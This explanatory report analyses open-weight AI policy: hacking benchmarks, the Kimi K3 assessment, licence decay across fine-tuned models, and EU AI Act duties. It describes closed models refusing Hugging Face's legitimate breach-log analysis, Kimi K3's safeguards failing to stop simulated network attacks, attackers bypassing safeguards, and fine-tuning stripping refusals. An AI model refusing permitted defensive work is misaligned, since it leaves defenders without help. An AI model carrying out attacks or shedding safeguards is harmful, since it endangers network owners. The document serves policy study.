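Open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones. The institute compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Lower prices benefit security teams checking their own software, but they also add to the risk because attackers save just as much.

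There is less evidence on competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at cloud prices in early 2024. A company that downloads the weights avoids that expense, so more companies can compete to sell products built on the model. Open weights are unlikely to increase competition among AI chip makers, because every copy of a model still has to run on somebody's hardware.

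### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented example of open weights helping defenders is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in. Closed models blocked the company's requests, so it used an open-weight model instead. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the requests contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code from its logs.

Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. The company says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies' teams got in touch.

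CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted organisations fuller access to its models. If Hugging Face had been in the programme before the attack, it might not have needed an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 to read the logs. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, draws roughly that lesson and wants American providers to control who gets which abilities rather than simply remove the safeguards. But trusted access came too late for the first and most urgent hours, and even with it, Hugging Face would have had to send the credentials to another company.

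GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it lacked the refusals that SaferAI tested for. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. This is a good argument for giving defenders an unrestricted model, but it supports publishing the weights only if vetting defenders would exclude too many of them or take too long.

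### A moving baseline

A comparison made on the day of release soon goes out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates from two kinds of test that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models on hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks with many steps, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the short-task result more because it has more short tasks. The gap across all abilities seems similar, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at four to eight months.

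The institute cautioned in July that open-weight models might not make the same jump in ability that closed models such as Mythos Preview had recently made. By September, Zhipu's newest model had made that jump in building exploits, according to the evidence the House committees cited.

The best open-weight score on ExploitBench rose quickly, from GLM-5.2's 24% in June to 32% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 in August. A developer who compared its new model with GLM-5.2 in early July would have had to redo the comparison twice by September. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a hacking test called CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and that even open-weight models have since begun to catch up with closed ones.

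The risk that an old release adds tends to shrink as other models improve, but people who modify the model can make it grow again. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025. Its reasoning ability made misuse more practical if someone got past its safeguards, and further fine-tuning could make it less safe. Tse and colleagues also recommend agreeing in advance on which changes should prompt a new comparison. Even after a model's weights are public, a new comparison can help defenders know what to prepare for and inform the decision about the next model.

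### Small increases that add up

If developers compare each new model only with the best one already available, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30 on some test of dangerous ability, experts consider a score of 60 unacceptable, and developers regard a five-point increase as small. After six such increases, an open-weight model scores 60, though each developer could truthfully say that its model added very little.

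Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss, asking one question about a fixed level of danger and another about progress beyond existing models. In the invented example, a fixed limit just below 60 would stop the sixth release even though that release adds only five points.

A fixed limit has the opposite weakness. Once someone has published a model above it, other developers who respect the limit give up the benefits of release but prevent little harm. So a fixed limit works best if it applies to all developers before any of them crosses it, which no single company can arrange.

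### Kimi K3 and releases near the frontier

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that K3's performance was close enough to that of the best American models to alarm people in Silicon Valley and Washington. British and American government testers examined the model's hacking ability while it was still available only as a hosted model and published their first results on 23 July.

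The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models. It didn't gain full control of the target program in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

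Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and nothing happened if the model set off an alarm, so real networks would usually be harder to attack.

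Comparing Kimi K3 with the closed models can make the risk added by releasing its weights look too small, because the testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account doesn't get the closed models in that state. GLM-5.2 is a better baseline for that criminal, and Kimi K3 was clearly stronger than GLM-5.2. Determined attackers can sometimes get past the safeguards on closed models, so the right baseline for them is somewhere between GLM-5.2 and the unprotected closed models. Kapoor and colleagues similarly say that analysts should test how well a hosted model's safeguards hold up before assuming that hosting is safer.

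Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing before release, with outside audits and monitoring afterwards, for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones. Kimi K3 didn't surpass the best closed models at hacking, so a rule based on that comparison alone would not have required these measures, even though the model gave many attackers the most capable tool they had ever been able to download. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

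### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 set off a dispute over whether the American government should restrict open-weight models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that a White House official accused Moonshot of improperly using American models to build Kimi K3, and that the treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions against companies that do this.

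Microsoft published an open letter on 24 July in response to this pressure, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small businesses build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one provider. They accept that the risks are "real and distinct", because nobody can take the weights back and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition because attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and because relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

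The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms, which is reasonable for faults that a developer can repair. But when a release is irreversible, it may be too late to prevent harm once it has been demonstrated. The letter would be stronger if the signatories specified what evidence, short of a disaster, should be enough to hold a model back.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*. He denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. His main worry is that authoritarian governments might build the most powerful AI, whether or not they publish the weights. In response,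 he favors limits on chip sales and action against companies that copy American models by training on their outputs on an industrial scale.

To address misuse, Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests should show whether a particular open-weight model adds risk. He agrees with the signatories about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition, but disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

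The two sides draw their examples from different fields. The letter uses computer security, where Hugging Face's experience supports its argument and a software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days. The other side uses biology, where nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. Both could be right about their own example, which would be a reason to test and limit models' biological abilities more strictly than their hacking abilities.

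Critics suspect Anthropic's motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The suspicion is understandable because Anthropic has a commercial interest, though so do many of the signatories. Amodei speaks favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. That would protect small developers but not an open-weight rival near the frontier. He also doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails the tests. The provider of a closed model could add filters and try again, but for an open-weight model, failing might amount to a ban.

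### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing system Drupal, supports open weights but accepts that a government might occasionally have to block a release. On dri.es, he proposes that it should do so only if there is clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people can already use?
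- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, or would people just get the model from another country or website?

He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparably severe, which excludes ordinary fraud and product failures. In July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

To answer the second question, the government has to consider what would happen if it did not intervene. In the invented example, if 80% of the harm would happen anyway, blocking the release can prevent at most 20 of the 100.

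Buytaert's first question has the same weakness as any test that considers only the risk each release adds. A series of releases could make catastrophic harm easy even if none made it *much* easier than the one before. Adding a fixed limit on dangerous abilities would correct this, as it did in OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss.

His test also puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas Özcan and colleagues would have the developer show that people can manage the risks. Under Buytaert's rule, a developer may publish an untested model because there is no clear evidence against it. Amodei's proposal could supply the missing evidence, and Buytaert himself wants developers to be responsible for testing, so the two are closer than the public quarrel suggests. But the tests would have to come early enough and be broad enough. The government testers published their first results on Kimi K3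 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, after running only a selection of their hacking tests.

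## What documents, licences and hosting sites pass down the chain

A company that builds on Kimi K3 benefits from the model's test results only if it receives them and can tell what to do about them. A developer has three main ways to pass information and rules to those who build on its model. A model card, published with the weights, describes the model. A use policy lists the uses the developer prohibits. A licence sets the legal terms on which others may copy, change and run the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls these the informational, normative and legal layers, and argues that developers need all three.

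### Why one layer can't replace another

Suppose a clinic wants to build a symptom checker on an open-weight model that often gets children's doses wrong.

| Layer | What it can give the clinic | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A warning about the doses | The clinic may go ahead anyway |
| Use policy | A rule against practising medicine without a licence | How often the model fails, and what happens to a clinic that breaks the rule |
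| Licence | A legal duty to follow the rule | Whether anyone will notice a breach, and how to make the product safe |

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* requires anyone who builds on the model to tell end users about the known dangers of their system. A builder can warn only about dangers it knows of, and it depends heavily on the developer's model card to learn about faults that arose in training.

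Licences pass both rules and risk down the chain. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its open-weight models before Gemma 4, make users solely responsible for deciding whether a model suits their purpose and exclude Google's liability as far as the law allows. Standard open-source licences usually have similar disclaimers. Google's position is easier to defend if users have enough information to judge whether a model is suitable.

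### What a downstream developer needs to be told

It is fair to hold a company responsible for a fault if it knew about the fault or could reasonably have found out. For an open-weight model, that takes five kinds of information:

- **Ancestry.** Which model this one was modified from, and which other models wrote its training examples or scored its answers. A model trained on another's outputs can pick up its biases and its habits of refusal without sharing any of its weights.
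- **Tests run.** Which version the developer tested, with how many prompts, who or what judged the answers, and whether testers tried tricks such as role-play or a slow escalation over many messages.
- **Known failures.** What goes wrong, how often and under what conditions.
- **Safeguards assumed.** Whether the developer expects someone to add filters, access controls or human review.
- **Changes that call for retesting.** Fine-tuning, merging with another model, compression, or giving the model new tools.

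Chae and colleagues wrote a template for a "safety card" that covers most of this. The card includes an estimate of the effort needed to bypass the model's safeguards, which few developers publish. Its safety results apply only to the exact release the developer tested, and anyone who modifies the model should test it again and update the card.

The template makes benchmark scores optional because Chae and colleagues consider where a model came from more important. A bank would probably want both, because it could know that a model was trained on another model's answers and still not know how often the model will reveal a customer's address.

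This information can shift the blame for an accident. Suppose the bank fine-tunes a model on customer-service text, the model loses some of its refusals, and a customer comes to harm. If the developer had published a warning and a simple test to run after fine-tuning, the bank would have little excuse for skipping the test. If the developer had seen the problem in its own tests and kept quiet, it would bear much of the blame. But an empty model card doesn't excuse the bank completely, since the bank can see the card is empty and test the model itself or choose another.

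Most real cards fall somewhere in between. Google DeepMind's card for *Gemma 4 31B*, a model with 31 billion parameters, gives scores on ability tests to a tenth of a percentage point, such as 85.2% on MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. On safety, it reports "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but gives no rates, number of prompts or examples of failure. The company does state that it ran the safety tests without filters, so a builder knows that the results describe the bare model. It also encourages developers to add safeguards suited to their product, but the card doesn't show them where the model is weakest.

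### What the most popular models disclose

Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They recorded each model's licence and use policy, and searched its model card for safety-related words, using a list based on a US government guide to generative AI risks.

| What the model came with | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
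| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| A use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The safety figures are probably too high, because the word list is broad. The words for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include "capability", which appears in nearly any description of a model, and the words for information security include "availability". This method counted 256 cards as mentioning weapons-related risks, but some may only have advertised what the model could do. A word count also can't distinguish a test result from a general disclaimer. Chae and colleagues found that many cards warned that a model might produce harmful content without explaining what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed.

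The figure for use policies is low partly because of how the researchers counted. Alibaba has a use policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but doesn't mention it in their model cards or licences, so the researchers left it out. Including it would have raised the share to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right for this purpose, since most users won't see a policy that doesn't come with the model.

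More popular models did not have fuller documentation. Differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words the model cards contained. All 500 models were popular, so the comparison is only between degrees of popularity, but one might still have expected a developer with millions of users to write more. The number of words depended more on who had made the model. Meta and Google tended to use many of them and Alibaba few. Customers evidently weren't putting much pressure on developers to explain the risks, or the pressure wasn't working.

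### Why permissive licences conflict with use policies

At least 61% of the 500 models came with a permissive open-source licence, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. These licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose, under a few conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. A licence that bans military use doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

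When a developer publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a use policy on its website, the licence permits uses that the policy prohibits. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence will often override the policy. The policy can still have some influence, because a company's compliance staff may follow it anyway and a hosting site may rely on it when deciding what to remove.

Some developers write the restrictions into the licence itself, as Meta did for Llama. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the BLOOM model, did the same with a "responsible AI licence". This removes the contradiction but leaves other doubts about enforcement:

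- Copyright protects human authorship, and a training program sets the weights, so courts may decide that nobody owns a copyright in them. A licence that works by granting copyright permission would then have little to withhold.
- The developer could rely on contract law instead, but a contract needs agreement. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, if users had no real notice of them. Someone who gets a copy from a third party may never have seen the link.
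- The developer has to find out about the breach, and it can't see what people do on their own machines.

The earlier Gemma terms require anyone who passes on a Gemma model, or a model trained to imitate one, to include Google's restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement with the next user. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", and a user whose agreement it terminates must delete every copy. Google could cut off access to a copy on its own servers, but it has to rely on users to delete copies on their own computers.

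Chae and colleagues propose a revised version of Apache 2.0 for open-weight models that includes a use policy and terms covering the model's outputs and training data. Large developers have instead been moving towards the unmodified licence. In April 2026, Google released Gemma 4, the first Gemma models under the ordinary Apache 2.0 licence. Google wrote in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers could now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". In August, Meta released a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

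Google has a point, because companies' lawyers already know Apache 2.0 but have to read each custom licence afresh, and an unenforceable ban takes up honest users' time without stopping dishonest ones. But Llama and Gemma models accounted for many of the use policies in the January count, so a new count could well be lower.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta prohibited the use of Llama for military purposes, warfare and espionage. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described using a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. Their work became widely known that November through a Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Pomfret and Pang also found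 a paper in which two researchers at a Chinese aviation company with military ties described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics.

Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. It could do little else. It could declare the licence terminated, but enforcing that would have required a court, presumably a Chinese one, to act against the army's own researchers. Meta's critics knew about ChatBIT only because the researchers had published a paper, and they would have found nothing if the army had kept its work secret.

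The case is better evidence of weak enforcement than of serious military harm. The researchers fine-tuned the model on only 100,000 military dialogue records, and Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice-president, questioned how much that could achieve. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

Later that month, Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) gives examples of the work, such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) extended the offer to allies in Europe and Asia and to NATO and EU institutions. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, other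 organisations whose plans the policy prohibits can write to the company with the details.

In practice, the ban worked more like a permit system. Lockheed Martin had good reason to want Meta's permission before using Llama for defence work, because it has contracts and a reputation to lose, but the Chinese academy had no such reason. Özcan and colleagues conclude from the case that the availability of the weights is a more pressing concern than any legal restriction on them. That is surely right for a foreign army, but less obviously so for the many ordinary companies whose lawyers read the licence and tell the engineers what they may build.

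### How restrictions disappear as people modify models

The ChatBIT researchers worked directly from Meta's model, so they could easily have looked up its terms. But many people start from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, merged or compressed, perhaps several times. The weights carry the model's abilities into each new version, but the restrictions are passed on only if each person who modifies the model restates them.

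Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often that happens. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They traced which models descended from which using the field where uploaders can name a base model, phrases in model cards such as "fine-tuned from", and endings in repository names that indicate compression. This produced 1,033,781 links between a parent model and a modified version.

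They then classified the licences with a program that searched for prohibitions near words for particular harms, such as surveillance or malware, and for the names of known restrictive licences. In a check against 200 licences, the program found 91% of those with ethical restrictions, and 96% of the licences it flagged had them. They found 1,916 original models with such restrictions and traced their descendants for up to ten steps.

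The share of descendants that still showed any restriction fell by half about every 1.31 steps. If the share starts at 100%, then after *h* steps it is roughly

2^(−*h* / 1.31),

which comes to 59% after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four.

When a model has no visible restrictions, its developer may have dropped them openly, or the model may just lack a licence. Xu and colleagues therefore also checked whether public records were enough to determine which restrictions applied. They counted a model as undecidable if licence information was missing for the model or any of its ancestors. They also counted some merged models as undecidable because their parents' terms conflicted.

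By this measure, only 38% of models one step from the original were auditable. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which the auditable share is 20% or less, which was the seventh.

The seven-step horizon depends on the 20% threshold. With a threshold of 40%, the horizon is a single step. Most modified models are only a few steps from an original, so the 38% figure probably matters more to an ordinary company choosing a model.

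The team compared this with PyPI, the main library of Python software packages, where each package lists the other packages it depends on in a form that programs can read. In chains that started from packages with strict licences, average strictness fell by about half after one step but then levelled off at 30% to 42% of the original between the third and fifth steps. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that openness alone doesn't make terms disappear. The comparison is loose because they measured something different in each case, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that a package remains a separate item with its own licence file, whereas a fine-tuned model is a new file that replaces the old one.

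The study covers one site at one time and leaves out repositories with restricted access, whose owners may be more careful about terms. It also measures public evidence of terms, not their legal force. A restriction may still bind people after every trace of it has gone from the model's page, so a builder could be breaking terms that no reasonable search would have found.

### What hosting sites can record and require

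A site such as Hugging Face receives every model that people upload, so it can keep the records together more easily than any single developer. Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if the site filled in missing licences. Under one rule, it would copy the strictest terms it could find among a model's ancestors. Under another, every model would need a declared licence, and the site would label a model restricted if none of its ancestors had known terms. The table shows how many steps the horizon would reach on average.

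| Share of missing licences the site deals with | Copy terms from ancestors | Require a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | more than 30 | more than 30 |

Partial enforcement achieves very little because one missing licence leaves every later model in the chain in doubt. If a hypothetical model has six ancestors with missing licences and the site has a 75% chance of repairing each, the chance that it repairs all six is 0.75⁶, or about 18%. Results at a 75% repair rate also varied widely depending on which models the site happened to repair.

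Requiring a declaration does better in the simulation, partly because the team's definition of success counts a model as auditable if the site labels it "restricted" by default. This holds even when nobody knows what the restrictions are or whether any ever existed. Wrong labels could discourage people from using harmless models. Copying terms from ancestor models is more informative, and would work well if the site did it automatically for almost every model.

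Both rules depend on the site knowing which models an upload was derived from. Someone who removes a model's refusals can upload the result under a new name and leave the base-model field empty. The site could look for similarities between the weights, using the fingerprinting techniques that the UK AI Security Institute wants distribution sites to adopt. These techniques would help less with a model trained on another model's outputs, since the two may have no weights in common.

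Builders can use signatures to check a download, and signatures could also record a model's ancestry. The original signature doesn't cover a fine-tuned copy, but each modifier could sign a statement giving the parent model's fingerprint and the terms it came with. Hosting sites could then refuse models without such a statement. Xu and colleagues recommend developing these chains of signed statements, though they describe the technology as immature. A valid signature would still only show who published a file, not whether the model is safe.

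Sites can also scan uploads, mainly for malicious code hidden in the files. According to Help Net Security, researchers at F5 Labs warned that scans are no guarantee even against this. These scans can't detect that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests. To find that out, the site would have to run the model on test prompts, which would be expensive for two million repositories but perhaps manageable for the few hundred most downloaded.

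Gating requires people to identify themselves or accept terms before they download a model. Chae and colleagues suggest making downloaders acknowledge the safety information as well. Gating addresses one of the legal problems, since a person who has clicked "I accept" can hardly claim not to have known about the use policy. It does not cover people who get the model from someone who has already passed the gate.

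As a last resort, Chae and colleagues would let sites delist or restrict models that people repeatedly and demonstrably misuse. Such misuse is hard to prove when it happens on private computers. Deleting all the "uncensored" models on Hugging Face would also take them away from security researchers who have good reasons to use them. Hiding the models from search results and showing a warning would at least stop people from downloading one by mistake.

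Hosts that run a model for customers have much more power, because they can set their own terms whatever the original licence allows. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) adds the company's own agreements to the Apache 2.0 licence that Meta chose. Google also adds its own terms to Gemma 4. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user named Dawid_M asked which uses were permitted and learned that Google's prohibited use policy applies to anyone who reaches the model through its API. Google can monitor API use for breaches and close accounts, but a customer who loses access can download the same weights under Apache 2.0 and use them without the policy.

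## When changing a model brings a developer's duties in law

A use policy constrains only people who have agreed to it or whose host enforces it, while a statute also applies to people who downloaded a modified copy of a model and never saw the terms. But lawmakers who want the developer of an open-weight model to test it, document it and report accidents have to define who counts as the developer once someone else has changed the weights.

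### Why the law needs a line

Most work falls between running a published model such as Alibaba's Qwen unchanged, which plainly does not make a new model, and training one from scratch, which plainly does. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank the usual changes from light to heavy: writing a better prompt, adjusting settings, connecting the model to a company's documents, fine-tuning, and distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

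If the law sets the threshold for a developer's duties too low, Airbnb would have to give regulators the same paperwork as an AI lab for teaching a small model one pricing rule. But with too high a threshold, a company could train a published model into something far more dangerous without taking on any of those duties. The original developer could also exploit a high threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a company that is barred from training on certain data and sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on that data instead.

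The cost of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which Davidson and others examined ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

### Three ways to deal with modified models

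Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compare three policies that a government could also combine.

A government could regulate modifiers directly. The regulator could then act against the person who made a model more dangerous, without going through the releasing developer. Well-meaning modifiers would know their legal duties, and even a simple register would show officials who was changing which models. But the number of modifiers makes this difficult. Microsoft's service for customising OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, some of which would stop modifying models while others would ignore the rules and hope to avoid detection. Many modifiers would also struggle to write a good safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), and those who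 weaken safeguards by accident may not know there is anything to report.

Alternatively, a government could require developers who release models to plan for what other people will do to them. Developers might have to test modified versions, leave a safety margin in their risk assessments, screen customers, restrict fine-tuning and warn modifiers about risky changes. The rules would then apply only to a few well-resourced companies, many of which already do some of these things. With open weights, however, only the testing, the safety margin and the warnings still work after release, and the regulator would have no power over a modifier who ignored a warning. Developers of hosted models might also overreact by forbidding useful modifications or storing customers' conversations for long periods.

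The lightest policy is to issue voluntary guidance and rely on existing law, especially the general duty to take reasonable care. Guidance needs no new legislation, and a government can use it to try out rules before making them compulsory. Courts can deal with harms that nobody foresaw, and they impose costs only after harm has happened. But the thousands of developers who modify models are free to ignore guidance, and an injured person may be unable to prove which developer was careless, or that the carelessness caused the injury.

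Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now for both the developers who release models and those who modify them. If a government regulates releasing developers, they think it should require those developers to consider later modifications. They would regulate a small group of modifiers only if harm from modified models continued despite these measures. They would wait partly because they found surprisingly few verified examples of such harm, though they add that harm is hard to trace to a particular modification. Waiting makes sense for harms that start small, but it is riskier for hacking and biology, where the first clear example could be a disaster. The paper also came out a year before open-weight models could build complete exploits.

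### What the EU requires of a model's provider

The European Union has gone furthest in putting such a line into practice. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain whom it considers responsible. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that many operations. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however much computing its training took.

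The Act holds the provider responsible, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. Uploading the weights to a public site counts as placing the model on the market, and the provider is the developer, not the site. So Alibaba can be the provider of a Qwen model that a Spanish company downloads from Hugging Face. If the company builds an application on the unchanged model, it may have duties for the application, but Alibaba keeps the duties for the model.

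In one case, a developer's duties for a model pass to another company even though no one has changed the weights. If the developer clearly and unequivocally excludes use in the EU, a company that still puts the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out providers' duties, which are lighter for some open-source models and heavier for models with "systemic risk".

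| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
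| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

Systemic risk means a risk specific to the most capable models that could have a significant impact across the EU, for example on public health or security. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove it from the class. This rule is sensible for open weights because a developer can't promise that the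 safeguards will stay in place.

Some of the duties for systemic risk fit open-weight models badly. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that monitoring use and protecting weights from theft do little about the risks once the weights are public. Evaluation before release fits much better. The Commission expects providers to carry out thorough assessments before key decisions in a model's life, and publishing the weights is surely one of those decisions.

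### Which open-source models are exempt

Before the guidelines came out, *Mitigating Cyber Risk* warned that the Act's exemption for "free and open-source" models could be too narrow or too broad. Hardly any well-known open-weight model would qualify if the exemption required published training data, but some powerful models might escape scrutiny if it covered any model that can be downloaded.

The European Commission requires the developer to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training data. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model for free. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires large companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. A model also doesn't qualify if the developer charges for access, though according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on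 the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), the developer can sell optional services if the model remains free and usable without them.

A developer can still restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. It could therefore ban using its model to build weapons and keep the exemption, although the Open Source Initiative would not accept the licence as open source.

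The EU justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and that publishing the weights already provides a good deal of transparency. But a bank that builds on a model can't learn its test results from the weights. The Commission accepts a similar point about training data, so open-source developers must still publish a summary of it. The exemption removes the duty to give downstream developers documentation, even though they have no provider running the model for them. It does spare volunteers and small laboratories some paperwork. Developers lose the exemption if their models pose systemic risk, but they can usually afford to do the work.

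### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than one third of the computation used to train the original model as an indication of such a change. The Commission published this figure in guidelines in July 2025 and formally adopted them that November, as BioDiritto notes.

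A modifier whose changes bring a developer's duties has to document only those changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the EU presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier also has to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

The line is a proportion because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a larger model. For a standard language model, BioDiritto gives the Commission's approximation as

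*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 50 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The one-third line for this model is therefore 10²⁴. Someone who fine-tuned all its weights would have to use about 3.3 trillion tokens to reach it, far more text than most companies have.

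Suppose a modifier uses 2 × 10²² operations, enough to train the model on about 67 billion tokens. This is a large fine-tuning job, but it uses only 2% of the compute needed to reach the threshold for taking on a developer's duties.

For comparison with these figures, OpenAI reported using 2.1 million H100 chip-hours for its larger gpt-oss model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if the chips averaged 40% of that, the total was roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The costs below assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

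| Training | Operations | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2,100,000 | $4.2 million |
| One-third line | 10²⁴ | 700,000 | $1.4 million |
| Example fine-tuning | 2 × 10²² | 14,000 | $28,000 |

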